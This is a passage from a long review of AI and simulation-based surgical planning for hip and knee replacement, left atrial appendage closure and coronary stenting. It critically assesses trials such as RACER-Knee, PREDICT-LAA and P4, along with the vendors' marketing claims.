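All eight studies came from China. None was randomised, and five used old records. The studies also changed two things at once, replacing a flat X-ray with a CT scan and a human planner with a program, so they cannot show how much of the gain is due to the AI. A surgeon can plan on a CT scan by hand, but it is slow. One study reported that manual planning took 185 minutes per case and its program took under two. Perhaps the scan provides most of the accuracy and the AI makes the scan practical to use.

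The usual standard for a correct size is also weak, because it is the size the surgeon implanted. A surgeon who has seen a plan for a size 50 cup will probably start near size 50 and stop if it grips, even if a 52 would have gripped too. The standard therefore favours whichever plan the surgeon saw.

AI planning may be less accurate for difficult hips. *Enhancing gait therapy with artificial intelligence* (Vijayvargiya, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) summarises a review of AI cup planning, which found that 80% to 85% of planned cup sizes were within one size of the correct one, but that the training data included few repeat operations or badly damaged sockets.

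### A knee plan, and the gaps between the bones

In a knee replacement, the surgeon saws off the worn end of the thighbone and the top of the shinbone, caps both with metal, and puts a plastic insert between them. The scan must include the hip and ankle because the surgeon aligns the whole leg. The team segments the scan and marks landmarks as for a hip replacement, and the robot's software works out the cuts and implant sizes, according to *Robotic arm-assisted total knee arthroplasty improves preoperative planning and intraoperative decision-making*.

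Some programs automate more of this work. *Assessment of preoperative planning and intraoperative accuracy of the AIKNEE system* evaluates one that finds the long axes of the thighbone and shinbone, measures the angles between them, estimates how much bone to remove and tests the fit of a virtual implant. The target is a straight line from hip to ankle, which surgeons call mechanical alignment. Some surgeons prefer instead to keep some of the patient's natural bow.

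A CT scan doesn't show how tight the ligaments are, so surgeons using a robot finish the plan during the operation. The robot tracks the position of each bone while the surgeon moves the leg, and its software displays the gap that the planned cuts would leave between the bones. The surgeon has to get four gaps right, on the inner and outer sides of the knee with the leg straight and with it bent. A gap that is too small makes the knee stiff, and one that is too large makes it unstable.

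Most adjustments affect more than one gap. Suppose the inner gap is 16 mm with the leg straight and 18 mm with it bent, and the surgeon wants 18 mm in both positions. Taking 2 mm more off the end of the thighbone widens the straight gap to 18 mm but doesn't change the bent gap, because in a bent knee the shinbone faces the back of the thighbone rather than its end. Taking the 2 mm off the shinbone would widen both gaps, to 18 mm and 20 mm. If the inner and outer gaps are 50 mm apart, tilting a cut by one degree changes one relative to the other by nearly 1 mm. Surgeons usually go through several rounds of adjustments.

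The model in *Software-based concordance analysis of a predictive surgical planning model*, published in November 2026, is meant to shorten the process. Researchers in Beijing trained it on 375 robot-assisted knee replacements at one hospital and tested it on 209 later ones by the same surgeons. They gave it the initial plan, the gaps that plan would produce and the gaps the surgeon wanted. It returned a new set of cuts, which the researchers entered into the robot's planning software to see what gaps would result.

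The new gaps missed their targets by 1.0 mm on average, compared with 2.0 mm for the initial plan. The share of gaps within 1 mm of target rose from 49.4% to 77.6%. But a knee needs all four gaps to be right, and only 43.1% of knees had all four within 1 mm, up from 11.0%. In 34 knees, at least one gap was more than 2 mm off, and the worst was 7 mm too tight. The model did worse in men, with an average miss of 1.3 mm, compared with 0.9 mm in women. Five of its plans included a negative cut depth, which a surgeon would have to correct before cutting.

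The researchers then compared the gaps in the model's plans with those in the plans the surgeons finally approved, and found that they differed by 0.86 mm on average. Of the 55 gaps that the model had put more than 2 mm off target, 45 were within 2 mm in the surgeons' plans. The researchers call these gaps corrected, but they did not record how the surgeons adjusted their plans, so the figure shows only that the approved plans were close to target where the model's were not.

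The researchers warn that both sets of gaps come from the robot's software. Nobody measured the gaps after the bone was removed. If the software misjudges how a knee will loosen after the surgeon cuts it, the model's plan and the surgeon's plan will share the error and still agree. The model also received the target gap as an input, and that target was 18 mm for 98% of the gaps, so the test gives little evidence of whether the model could plan for a surgeon who wanted a different target. The study also excluded 23 knees that were too deformed for the standard robotic workflow, though help with planning might have been most useful for those knees.

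### When nobody changes the plan

In the Fujian hip series, the surgeon reviewed the program's segmentation and plan for each of the 95 patients and could edit both. Lu and colleagues report that he changed none of them. By contrast, surgeons in one of the knee studies that Lambrechts and colleagues cite changed nine in ten default plans.

The surgeon often departed from the hip plans. Only 59 of the 95 patients received the planned cup size and 61 the planned stem size, and in 15 patients the cup was more than one size away from the plan. After surgery, 93% of the cups were in the Lewinnek safe zone and most legs were almost equal in length. These results are consistent with the plans being very good, but they measure the finished operation, including any changes the surgeon made during surgery.

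So the surgeon did depart from the plans, but during the operation, and the 0% excludes those changes. The study allowed changes for bone quality, bone defects, tight soft tissue or difficulty reaching the joint. This can be a sensible way to work, because a surgeon finds out whether a cup grips by trying it, and has little reason to spend ten minutes the day before reconsidering a number that he will test by hand. The knee surgeons in Beijing also adjusted their plans during the operation, but they did so in the robot's software, which saved the final version. Much of the difference between the two studies may come from the stage at which each one measured changes.

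It is also possible that the surgeon barely checked the plans. The paper doesn't report how long he spent on each one or what he looked for. It would be remarkable if none of 95 deformed hips in a row had a segmentation worth correcting, although a surgeon can reasonably ignore a small labelling error that doesn't affect the implant. Notes on why each of the 36 cups differed from the plan would have helped show whether closer checking could have caught the problems. If the usual reason was soft bone, which the scan could not have shown, the plans were reasonable, but if the planned cups were usually plainly the wrong size for the socket, somebody could have caught that on the screen.

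Research on knee replacement suggests that checking the plan before the operation is worth the effort. Lambrechts and colleagues cite one study in which the manufacturer's default plans predicted about 80% of the implant sizes that surgeons used, while the plans surgeons had corrected predicted more than 90%. Another study, of 50 cases, found that accepting the default plans unchecked would have led to significantly more changes during the operation. In both studies, the surgeons' edits improved the plans, at least as predictions of what the surgeons would do.

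### What a program learns from surgeons' edits

In 2022 Lambrechts and colleagues used those edits as training data to build a planner for each of 39 surgeons, which cut the average number of corrections per plan by 39.7%.

Each planner used the manufacturer's default plan and a description of the patient's bones to predict the surgeon's final value for each of the 14 numbers. The description included landmark positions, the general shape of the bone, and faults such as an implant overhanging the edge. The researchers trained each planner on 70% of that surgeon's cases and tested it on the rest. Every half millimetre, half degree or full implant size of error counted as one correction.

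This kind of planner learns one surgeon's habits, including how they vary with anatomy. Suppose the default plan slopes the shinbone cut backwards by 3 degrees, one surgeon usually changes that to 5, and another changes it to 7 in patients with a steep natural slope. For the same patient with a steep slope, the first surgeon's planner will propose 5 degrees and the second's will propose 7. Both plans would pass the test even if one slope is worse for the patient. Expert agreement has this weakness as a test in every specialty.

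A planner also can't distinguish a considered decision from a lack of attention, so if a surgeon approves default plans without looking at them, it will learn that the surgeon wants the defaults. For two of the 39 surgeons, the learned plans were no better than the defaults. Among surgeons who made more than three changes per plan on average, the planners saved 48% of corrections, compared with 40% across all surgeons. A program could have learned nothing from the Fujian surgeon's desk edits, but it might have learned a good deal from the implants he actually used.

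The surgeons made their final plans by editing the manufacturer's default, and people who edit a draft tend to stop once it is good enough. They might have reached different final plans if they had started from the learned plan. The 2022 test measured how many corrections would turn the learned plans into the surgeons' earlier final plans, but the surgeons did not edit the learned plans themselves.

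The Beijing model also learned from past operations, but the researchers scored it on whether its cuts would produce the gaps the surgeon had asked for. They argue that this matters more than whether each cut resembles the surgeon's. Different sets of cuts can give the same four gaps, so checking the gaps is a better test, provided that the gaps on the screen match those in the knee and that 18 mm is the right gap to ask for.

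### Does a more accurate knee feel better?

Robots can help surgeons carry out a plan more exactly. The best evidence on whether patients benefit comes from RACER-Knee, a British trial of Stryker's Mako robot whose results came out in August 2026. University of Warwick's *Robotic assisted knee replacement gives the same patient outcomes* describes it as the largest trial of its kind in which neither patients nor assessors knew whether the robot had been used. It included 339 patients and 33 surgeons at ten hospitals. Public money funded the trial, and Stryker paid the extra cost of the robotic operations but took no part in the analysis.

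The main measure was the Forgotten Joint Score, which runs from 0 to 100, with higher scores meaning that patients notice the artificial joint less in daily life. After a year the average was 49.2 with the robot and 50.2 without, according to HealthDay (2026). The adjusted difference was 1.5 points in favour of ordinary instruments, with a 95% confidence interval from 7.5 points worse with the robot to 4.5 points better. The researchers had designed the trial to detect a difference of 12 points. Pain and walking were also similar, and 16 patients in each group had a serious adverse event. The robotic operations took 10.5 minutes longer on average and cost about £950 more.

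The robot worked as intended mechanically. Vaishya (2026), in *RACER-Knee Trial*, reports that the leg's angle ended up an average of 2.0 degrees from the plan with the robot and 2.8 degrees without it. All the surgeons had used the Mako robot before, so inexperience is unlikely to explain the lack of benefit.

The RACER-Knee trial doesn't show whether computed plans are any good. According to its registry entry, ISRCTN's *A comparison of standard versus robotic total knee replacement* (2020), patients in both groups were to have the same CT scan and a 3D plan, so that the comparison would isolate the effect of the robot. Patients in the standard-surgery group also had the small extra cuts needed for the robot's markers, so that they couldn't guess which group they were in. The trial therefore tested the effect of carrying out a plan more exactly, and patients noticed no difference in the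 first year.

Some earlier studies were more favourable. *Robotic-assisted total knee arthroplasty with MAKO is associated with improved functional outcomes* pooled seven studies and found a Forgotten Joint Score 5.5 points higher with the robot at six to twelve months, though results varied widely between studies. *Forgotten joint score one year after robot-assisted total knee arthroplasty* (Guerreiro, de Souza and colleagues, 2026) reported scores of 72.5 with the robot and 61.8 without. That study was retrospective and its 181 patients were not randomised, so the two groups may have differed before surgery. Patients who know they had the robot may also rate their knees more highly.

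*Imageless handheld robotic-assisted total knee arthroplasty showed better clinical outcomes* (2025), a randomised trial, also found significantly higher patient-reported scores a year after surgery, using a robot other than the Mako that works without a CT scan. *Robotic vs. conventional total knee arthroplasty over two decades* reviewed nine randomised trials with 627 knees and found fewer badly aligned legs with robots but no significant clinical advantage. For the Mako, RACER-Knee deserves the most weight because it was large and patients scored their own knees without knowing which treatment they had received. Its confidence interval also rules out an average gain as large as 5.5 points in patients like those in the trial.

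One explanation for the result is that surgeons don't know exactly where a knee implant should go. Edward Davis, one of the trial's two leaders, said surgeons need to understand the ideal position better before they can benefit from the robot's precision. If the best angle for a patient is 4 degrees from the planned one, getting within 2 degrees of the plan instead of 3 doesn't help much. Another explanation is that most knees may tolerate errors of a few degrees, in which case better targets won't help much either.

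Trials that use a robot in both groups and vary only the target can help separate these explanations. In *Mechanical Versus Restrictive Kinematic Alignment in Robotic-Assisted Total Knee Arthroplasty*, surgeons aimed for a straight leg of 180 degrees in one group and a slight bow of 177 degrees in the other. They came within about 1.5 degrees of the target in both groups. Patients with the slight bow had less pain and more movement two weeks after surgery, but the long-term results were equivalent.

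Zin, Tun and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Versus Mechanical Alignment in Robotic-Assisted Primary Total Knee Arthroplasty*, reviewed seven randomised trials of functional alignment, a more individual target. The surgeon adjusts the implant, within limits, to suit the patient's ligaments, whereas mechanical alignment more often requires cutting ligaments to suit the implant. Surgeons cut fewer ligaments with functional alignment, but patients did not consistently report better knees. Pooling early Forgotten Joint Scores from two trials gave a difference of 8.6 points in favour of functional alignment, but the confidence interval, calculated with a method suited to so few studies, ran from 17 points worse to 34 points better. The reviewers rated the certainty of the main findings as very low, and they may have missed trials because they could not verify one of their database searches.

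These results make it harder to justify a planning program on accuracy alone. A program that saves a surgeon eight minutes of editing, or warns that no stem will fit, is useful even if patients' scores stay the same. Showing that its plans give people better knees would require a trial that compares planning methods using patients' own reports of how their knees are doing. Longer follow-up might also show that accuracy matters, since a slightly misplaced implant could wear out or loosen years later. The RACER-Knee team will follow its patients for ten years.

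For hips, the main trial is a sister study, the University of Warwick's *RACER-Hip*. It is randomised, and its main measure is the Forgotten Joint Score at 12 months. Its web page gave no results as of July 2026. The University of Hong Kong's medical faculty (HKUMed, 2026) announced in April that 0.6% of robotic hip replacements in its own study had led to another operation within 90 days, compared with 2.5% of conventional ones. If patients were not randomly assigned to robotic surgery, differences between the two groups could account for some of that gap.

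## Simulating a heart implant before closing the left atrial appendage

A cardiologist closing the left atrial appendage works through a catheter in a beating heart and has to judge the implant's fit from X-ray and ultrasound images rather than by touch. The appendage is a small pouch off the left atrium, the chamber that receives blood from the lungs. In atrial fibrillation, the atrium beats irregularly and weakly, so blood can stagnate in the pouch and clot, and a clot that escapes can reach the brain. *Preliminary findings on left atrial appendage occlusion simulations applying different endocardial devices* (D’Alessandro, Falanga and colleagues, 2023) reports that atrial fibrillation raises the risk of stroke about fivefold and that clots form most often in the appendage.

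Most patients take blood thinners to prevent this, but some bleed too easily, so a cardiologist can seal off the pouch instead. The cardiologist passes a catheter through the wall between the two atria and releases a folded metal-mesh implant in the appendage. Most of the studies below used Abbott's Amplatzer Amulet, which has a lobe that grips the inside of the pouch and a disc that covers the opening.

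Left atrial appendages vary in shape, and cardiologists classify them as chicken wing, windsock, cactus or cauliflower. The part that the implant's lobe has to grip is often oval. In one of the 15 patients described in *Clinical Impact of Preprocedural CT-Based 3D Computational Simulation of Left Atrial Appendage* (Buysschaert and Viaene, 2021), it measured 21 by 36 mm, and a round implant had to fill it. Ultrasound tends to give smaller measurements than CT, and the appendage shrinks when a patient is short of fluid. An implant that is too small can leak or come loose, and one that is too large may not sit properly. In studies that Buysschaert and Viaene cite, operators changed the implant size during 6% to 38% of procedures.

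Leaks around the implant are now a more common problem than failure to place it. Agarwal, Ranard and colleagues (2025), in *Advanced Computer Simulation Based on Cardiac Imaging in Planning of Structural Heart*, cite US registry data in which more than 98% of implantations succeeded, but one patient in four had a leak 45 days later. Even small leaks are associated with a higher rate of clots.

### From CT scan to simulated implant

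HEARTguide, developed by the Belgian company FEops and now marketed by Materialise, lets operators see before the procedure how different implants would fit. The hospital uploads a CT scan, and FEops analysts turn it into a 3D model of the appendage. They combine this with a ready-made model of the implant and simulate its release. They repeat this for several sizes, each in a shallow and a deep position.

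The cardiologist receives a report and a 3D model that opens in a web browser. These show how much the appendage would deform each implant, and a colour map shows the gap between implant and wall, from green for contact to red for 2 mm. For a 70-year-old man in the 2021 series, the team had chosen a 25 mm Amulet from ordinary measurements and rated its confidence 6 out of 10. In the simulation, the appendage compressed a 22 mm device by only 5% to 6%, too little for a good grip, and a 25 mm device by 13% to 14%. The team kept the 25 mm device, chose the deep position and raised its confidence to 8.

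Machine learning is used in the first step. Skalidis, Stalikas and colleagues (2025), in *Digital twins and simulations in transcatheter coronary and structural heart interventions*, describe AI-assisted segmentation whose output goes into a finite-element model. Finite-element software divides the implant and the wall into many small pieces, gives each a stiffness, and calculates how they push on one another as the frame springs open. This calculation uses ordinary mechanics and an assumed stiffness for the appendage wall. FEops calls the product AI-enabled, but the FDA's (2025) clearance document for the latest version does not mention machine learning.

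The FDA cleared HEARTguide to predict how the implant's frame will deform, a much narrower claim than preventing leaks or strokes. FDA rules for this kind of software, reproduced by the consultancy Innolitics, require developers to compare simulations with clinical data across the full range of patients and implant sizes, but do not require proof that patients do better.

Agarwal and colleagues summarise an early test by Bavo and colleagues on 30 patients. Predicted frame shapes correlated closely with those on scans taken after the procedure (R² of at least 0.91). Predicting leaks was harder, with a sensitivity of 81% and a specificity of 77%. If 40 of 100 patients were going to have a leak, the simulation would correctly predict about 32 of the leaks, miss about eight, and give false alarms for about 14 of the other 60 patients.

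Ranard and colleagues ran a second test with 22 patients whose operators had not seen the simulations. Korsholm and Nielsen-Kudsk (2022) point out in *The Art of Planning a Left Atrial Appendage Closure* that the operator's choice differed from the simulated one in nine patients (41%). In six of them the operator used a larger implant, and in the other three only the position differed. None of the 22 patients had a leak or complication, so the operators' choices worked. The simulated choices might have worked too, since more than one size can suit the same appendage.

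### What PREDICT-LAA found

The main evidence is PREDICT-LAA, a randomised trial reported by De Backer, Iriart and colleagues (2023) in *Impact of Computational Modeling on Transcatheter Left Atrial Appendage Closure Efficiency*. The researchers took 200 patients due to receive an Amulet and assigned them 1:1 to standard planning alone or with HEARTguide simulations. All the patients had a CT scan beforehand, so the trial tested what simulation adds to a scan. FEops and Abbott helped fund the trial but had no role in the analysis. Several of the researchers, including De Backer, had received fees or grants from Abbott.

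The primary endpoint was a substantial leak past the lobe (grade 3 or 4, where 4 is the highest), a clot on the device, or both, on a CT scan about 90 days after the procedure. The people reading the scans did not know which group a patient was in, though the operators did. Of the 200 patients, 197 had the procedure and 181 had a usable follow-up scan.

| Outcome | Standard planning | With simulation | P value |
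|---|---|---|---|
| **Substantial leak or clot (primary endpoint)** | 38 of 91 (41.8%) | 26 of 90 (28.9%) | 0.08 |
| Substantial leak | 34 of 91 (37.4%) | 25 of 90 (27.8%) | 0.20 |
| Clot on the device | 5 of 91 (5.5%) | 1 of 90 (1.1%) | 0.21 |
| Complete closure | 40 of 91 (44.0%) | 55 of 90 (61.1%) | 0.03 |
| Disc pulled into the appendage | 17 of 91 (18.7%) | 7 of 90 (7.8%) | 0.04 |
| Two or more devices used | 16 of 97 (16.5%) | 3 of 100 (3.0%) | <0.01 |
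| More than three repositionings | 22 of 97 (22.7%) | 10 of 100 (10.0%) | 0.02 |
| Average procedure time | 55.2 min | 45.1 min | 0.01 |
| Average radiation time | 17.6 min | 12.5 min | <0.001 |
| Average contrast dye | 80 mL | 59 mL | 0.02 |

The difference in the trial's primary endpoint was not statistically significant. It favoured simulation by 12.9 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 26.1 points better to 1.1 points worse, so the result is compatible with a large benefit or with none. The relative risk was 0.69 (0.46 to 1.04).

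The trial was too small to settle the question. The researchers had very optimistically assumed that simulation would cut the rate of the endpoint by 65%, from 30% of patients to about 10%. By the usual formula, a trial would need about 210 scanned patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 12.9 percentage points, and this one had about 90 in each.

Complete closure, a secondary endpoint, meant no leak at all and a disc that had not slipped into the appendage. The relative benefit was 1.44 (1.05 to 1.98), with one more complete closure for every six patients planned with simulation. De Backer and colleagues suggest that this might have been a more robust primary endpoint, partly because dye can also leak through the mesh of an Amulet. But complete closure also requires no leak, so leaks through the mesh would affect it too, and they made the suggestion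 after seeing the results. They did not adjust for testing many outcomes, and a P value of 0.03 would not be significant after a strict correction for the 11 comparisons in their main results.

The procedural gains are more convincing. Operators used 103 devices in the simulation group and, in the standard group, 115 according to the paper's text or 118 according to its abstract. They repositioned devices 104 times with simulation and 195 times without it. Operators who knew they had a simulation may have been more willing to accept the first position, which would exaggerate the benefit. But follow-up scans looked somewhat better in the simulation group, so there is no sign that they settled for poor positions.

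All these outcomes are surrogates for stroke, but there is weak evidence that disc position matters. Four of the six clots were on the 24 discs that had slipped into the appendage, and two were on the other 157. In the first 90 days, four patients in the standard group and one in the simulation group had a stroke or another clot-related event, which is far too few to compare the groups.

### The company's version

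FEops announced the publication in February 2023. According to Cardiac Interventions Today's *FEops HeartGuide for LAAC Procedures Studied in Published PREDICT-LAA Trial* (2023), the company said that planning with HEARTguide had led to "significant improvement of procedural efficiency and outcomes". The article reports fewer devices and repositionings, shorter procedures, and less radiation and contrast, which match the paper reasonably well.

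The claim about outcomes is only partly accurate. Complete closure and disc position differed significantly before any correction, but the claim omits the primary endpoint. It also lists an 80% lower risk of clots on the device as a significant improvement. That difference was not significant. It was based on five patients with clots in one group and one in the other, with a P value of 0.21 and a confidence interval from 98% lower to 70% higher.

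Two of Materialise's current marketing pieces also omit the missed endpoint. *Left Atrial Appendage Occlusion* accurately advertises "100% success with no complications in the simulation group". But with no complications in 100 patients, the true rate could still be about 3%, and the standard group had only two complications in 97 patients. A longer article, *Predictive Simulation in Left Atrial Appendage Occlusion*, puts the saving at "5.7x fewer devices used". That figure is the ratio between the shares of patients who needed more than one device, 17% and 3%. The total number of devices used fell by 10% to 13%.

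The paper is worded more carefully, since its abstract gives the primary result with its P value and describes it as a trend. But De Backer and colleagues still conclude that the trial demonstrates better efficiency, efficacy and safety. The evidence supports better efficiency but is suggestive at best for efficacy and safety.

### PRECISE LAAO and longer follow-up

*Decisional Impact of CT-Based 3D Computational Modeling in Left Atrial Appendage Occlusion* (De Cock, Lochy and colleagues, 2024) reports PRECISE LAAO, a study of 102 patients at six centres that tested whether simulation changes the operator's choice of device size. Each team recorded its choice of Amulet size before it could open the simulation, recorded a second choice after viewing it, and then implanted the size it thought best.

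The first choice matched the implanted size in 61 patients (59.8%) and the second in 92 (90.2%). Teams changed their choice in 35 patients and implanted the new size in 33 of them. Only 42 patients had a CT scan as part of standard planning, so some of the improvement could have come from seeing a scan rather than from the simulation. The scan probably doesn't explain all of the improvement, since the simulation also led teams to switch to the implanted size in 15 of those 42 patients.

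The researchers call these changes correct, but they judge them against the size implanted by people who had seen the plan, the same weak standard as in hip planning. In the study by Ranard and colleagues, operators had not seen the simulations, and the simulated sizes included the implanted one in only 73% of patients. That study was small and used a different implant, but one would expect a lower rate if seeing the simulation influences the choice. FEops funded PRECISE LAAO, which had no control group. Agarwal and colleagues mistakenly list its two percentages as rates of complete closure, which would make the trial look like strong evidence that simulation prevents leaks.

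In a fuller analysis, *Clinical Value of CT-Based 3D Computational Modeling in Left Atrial Appendage Occlusion* (De Cock, Lochy and colleagues, 2025), the teams' average certainty rose from 6.7 to 7.6 out of 10 after they saw the simulation. They rated it helpful in 90% of cases.

The later studies follow patients for longer but are weaker in design. Garot, Gall and colleagues (2025), in *Left atrial appendage closure guided by fusion of 3D computational modelling*, looked back at 106 patients whose operators had the simulated implant overlaid on the live X-ray. Every implantation succeeded, and 89% of the patients counted for the main endpoint needed only one device and had no moderate or larger leak and no clot on the device. Over a median of 405 days, two patients had a stroke and four died. The study had no control group, so it can't show whether ordinary planning would have done worse.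 Operators placed a single device at the first attempt in 46% of these patients, compared with 58% of the simulation group in PREDICT-LAA. The overlay therefore brought no obvious further gain, although the patients and implants differed between the two studies.

Materialise also cites a 2025 study that found leaks in 6% of patients at first and 2% after a year. These rates are far lower than PREDICT-LAA's, but leak rates depend heavily on the imaging method, since CT finds many more leaks than ultrasound does. An American study that Materialise describes reported that procedures were 34 minutes shorter with simulation, over three times the saving in the randomised trial.

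### What the operator still decided

HEARTguide does not recommend an implant size. In the simulation group of PREDICT-LAA, operators had to review the simulated options carefully before starting, but they chose the size and depth themselves. During the procedure they followed their hospital's usual practice and decided when to reposition the implant, change it or give up. The trial therefore tested the effect of showing operators simulations and cannot show whether they should follow a recommendation. The analysis kept two patients in the simulation group whose scans were too poor to simulate.

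In the main paper, De Backer and colleagues don't report how often operators implanted the size they had picked from the simulations, or how often they reached the simulated depth. They report correct size selection in 97% of cases, but this means that 97 of the 100 patients needed only one device. An operator who picked a 28 mm implant from the simulations, then decided in the procedure room to use a 31 mm one and succeeded first time, would count as correct. The closest available figure is the 90.2% from PRECISE LAAO, which covers size but not depth.

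In one patient described by Buysschaert and Viaene, the team chose a 25 mm device both before and after seeing the simulation, but its confidence fell from 8 to 6, and it implanted a 28 mm device instead. In another, the simulation showed that a 31 mm device would not touch the upper rear wall of the appendage. The team tried it anyway, but the device came loose at every gentle tug. After several attempts the team stopped, and the patient stayed on warfarin, a blood thinner. In retrospect, Buysschaert and Viaene think it might have been better to simulate a different type of implant first.

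## Planning coronary stents from a CT scan

Software can also simulate a coronary stent before a cardiologist places it by catheter. The simulation predicts blood flow as well as fit, and the cardiologist can check the blood flow prediction minutes after placing the stent by measuring the pressure in the artery.

Fatty deposits called plaque can narrow the coronary arteries, which supply blood to the heart muscle, causing chest pain and sometimes a heart attack. In percutaneous coronary intervention (PCI), the cardiologist threads a wire past the narrowing, widens it with a balloon and leaves a metal mesh tube called a stent to hold the artery open. The cardiologist has to decide which narrowing to treat, where the stent should start and end, how wide it should be, and whether to break up hard calcium first. A stent that is too short can end in diseased artery, while one that is too long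 leaves unnecessary metal in the artery.

Most cardiologists make these decisions from angiography, an X-ray film of dye running through the artery. It outlines the channel but doesn't show the wall. Intravascular ultrasound (IVUS) uses a tiny probe inside the artery to show the wall. But Daniele Andreini, a cardiologist in Milan, says in Italpress' *In sala operatoria un nuovo strumento contro la coronaropatia* (2026) that it guides fewer than 10% of procedures, in Italy and elsewhere, because of its cost and the training it takes. A CT scan also shows the wall and its calcium, and many patients with chest pain now have one anyway.

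### From a pressure ratio to a virtual stent

A narrowing that looks severe may barely limit blood flow, so cardiologists measure its effect with the fractional flow reserve (FFR). They pass a pressure sensor beyond the narrowing and give a drug that opens up the small vessels downstream to maximize flow. FFR is the pressure beyond the narrowing divided by the pressure in the aorta, the large artery that feeds the coronaries. If the aortic pressure is 92 mmHg and the pressure beyond the narrowing is 69 mmHg, the FFR is 69/92 = 0.75, so the artery can deliver about 75% of the flow it could with no narrowing. If a stent raises the pressure beyond the narrowing to 81 mmHg, the FFR becomes 81/92 = 0.88.

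Cardiologists usually consider a stent when the FFR is 0.80 or lower, but many patients below that threshold do well on drugs alone. In *A Closer Look at the P4 Trial and CCTA-Guided PCI*, the radiologist Cademartiri (2026) cites a registry of patients with a CT-derived FFR of 0.80 or lower and an artery at least half blocked. A year later, about 55% of them had not had a stent or bypass.

Software can estimate FFR from a CT scan, without a wire in the artery. The best-known program, from the Californian company HeartFlow, segments the coronary arteries and calculates how blood would flow through them. The scan shows the shape of the arteries but not the resistance of the millions of small vessels downstream, so the software has to assume a value for it, based on factors such as the amount of heart muscle and the size of each branch. It also has to assume how far the drug would lower that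 resistance.

To plan a stent, the operator marks a stretch of artery on the model. HeartFlow's planner widens the channel there as a stent would and recalculates the FFR. The operator can then try a longer stent, or one placed further down the artery, and compare the results.

The recalculation matters most when an artery has two narrowings, because opening one increases the flow through the other. A simple model treats each narrowing as a fixed resistance, like resistors in a row:

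FFR = Rm/(R1 + R2 + Rm)

- R1 and R2 are the resistances of the first and second narrowing.
- Rm is the resistance of the small vessels downstream.

Suppose the aortic pressure is 100 mmHg, and the pressure falls by 15 mmHg at the first narrowing and 18 at the second. The pressure beyond both is 67, so the FFR is 0.67. The resistances are proportional to these pressures, so R1, R2 and Rm can be 15, 18 and 67. A stent at the first narrowing removes R1 from the formula, which gives an FFR of 67/(18 + 67) = 0.79, just below the threshold. Adding back the 15 mmHg lost there would give 0.82, just above the threshold, but this ignores the extra flow, which increases the pressure loss at the second narrowing. The error is larger in a real artery, where pressure loss rises faster than flow. A stent at the second narrowing instead would give 67/(15 + 67) = 0.82.

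Other programs skip the flow equations. Elucid, a company in Boston, trained a machine-learning model on FFR values measured with a wire. The model estimates FFR from the shape of the artery and the make-up of its plaque. Elucid (2026) says that in a study of 491 arteries in 347 patients, the model put 92.9% on the correct side of the 0.80 threshold. Among the 145 arteries with a measured FFR between 0.75 and 0.85, it classified 84.1% correctly. About 23 of the roughly 35 misclassified arteries were therefore near the threshold, where a small error in the estimate can change the classification. The study compared estimated with measured FFR in arteries as they were, so it doesn't show how well a learned model would predict the effect of a stent.

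### How well the planner predicted FFR

The main test of HeartFlow's planner was the P3 study, which Sonck, Nagumo and colleagues published in 2022 as *Clinical Validation of a Virtual Planner for Coronary Interventions*. *Rationale and design of the precise percutaneous coronary intervention plan (P3) study* specifies that all patients must have a measured FFR of 0.80 or lower before treatment. Operators measured the FFR again after placing the stent, and the researchers compared the result with the planner's prediction.

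Measured FFR after stenting averaged 0.88, close to the average prediction of 0.86, but individual predictions were much less exact. About 95% of measured values should fall between 0.12 below the prediction and 0.15 above it (the 95% limits of agreement). If the planner predicts 0.86, the measured value could therefore be anywhere from 0.74, which is low enough to justify another stent, to a perfect 1.00.

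Sonck and colleagues conclude that the planner was accurate and precise. It was accurate on average, but the claim of precision is harder to accept, because the differences between prediction and measurement had a standard deviation of 0.07, while the measured values had a standard deviation of only 0.06. Guessing 0.88 for every patient would have done about as well. The planner correctly predicted that stents would help, but it seems to have been poor at identifying the patients they would help least.

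This is partly because good stenting brought most patients to a similar FFR, leaving little variation to predict. Operators guided the stents with optical coherence tomography, which images the artery from inside with light, and could use those images and the pressure measurements to improve the result. Their adjustments may also help explain why the measured values were slightly higher than the predictions.

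The planner was better at predicting the size of the stent's narrowest point. Its predicted area averaged 5.0 mm² (a diameter of about 2.5 mm), compared with 5.6 mm² (about 2.7 mm) on the light-based images. The differences between predicted and measured areas had a standard deviation of 1.21 mm², well below the 2.01 mm² spread of the measured areas, so the predictions did help distinguish one patient from another. Individual predictions could still be well off, since a predicted area of 5.0 mm² was compatible with a true diameter of anywhere from about 2.0 to 3.2 mm.

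An operator mainly wants to know which of two stents would work better in the same artery. Suppose the planner predicts an FFR of 0.84 with a 20 mm stent and 0.88 with a 32 mm one. That difference is much smaller than the error of a single prediction, but an error in the assumed resistance would shift both predictions in the same direction, so the ranking could still be right. P3 couldn't test the ranking, because once an artery has received a 32 mm stent, an operator can't measure what its FFR would have been with a 20 mm one.

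### P4: CT planning against ultrasound

The P4 trial, published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in November 2026, tested whether patients do as well when the operator plans from a CT scan as when the operator uses ultrasound during the procedure. The researchers randomly assigned 1,105 patients at 23 centres in eight countries, 556 to CT guidance and 549 to ultrasound. Every patient had at least one artery narrowed by more than 70% and a CT-derived FFR of 0.80 or lower.

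Operators in the CT group were to use the planner's simulations before and during the procedure, according to *The Role of Multimodality Imaging (CT & MR)*, a review written during the trial. The CT plan included the artery's calcium and width as well as the virtual stent.

The primary endpoint was target-vessel failure within a year, defined as death from heart disease, a heart attack caused by the treated artery, or another procedure on that artery because it was not supplying enough blood. The figures below come from Italpress and from Hall's *Could a CCTA-Guided Approach Provide a Viable Alternative to Intravascular Ultrasound Guidance* (2026).

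| Outcome | CT guidance | Ultrasound guidance |
|---|---|---|
| **Target-vessel failure at one year (primary endpoint)** | 4.1% | 4.6% |
| Median procedure time | 46 min | 63 min |
| Contrast dye | 150 mL | 170 mL |
| Advanced devices for calcium | 9.2% | 3.8% |
| Clinical complications of the procedure | 6 | 9 |

CT guidance was non-inferior to ultrasound, with a margin of 4.5 percentage points. Cademartiri points out that this margin was almost as large as the failure rate in the ultrasound group, which was 4.6%. It would have allowed a true failure rate of 9.1% with CT guidance. A fixed margin becomes more lenient as failures become rarer, and the researchers say that heavy use of recommended drugs may have affected the failure rate.

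The trial would have met even a 2-point margin, though, which is less than half the one it used. A rough 95% confidence interval, calculated from the two percentages and the group sizes, runs from 2.9 points better with CT guidance to 1.9 points worse. But a trial of this size can't rule out the worse end of that range, where the failure rate would be 6.5% instead of 4.6%, about 40% higher.

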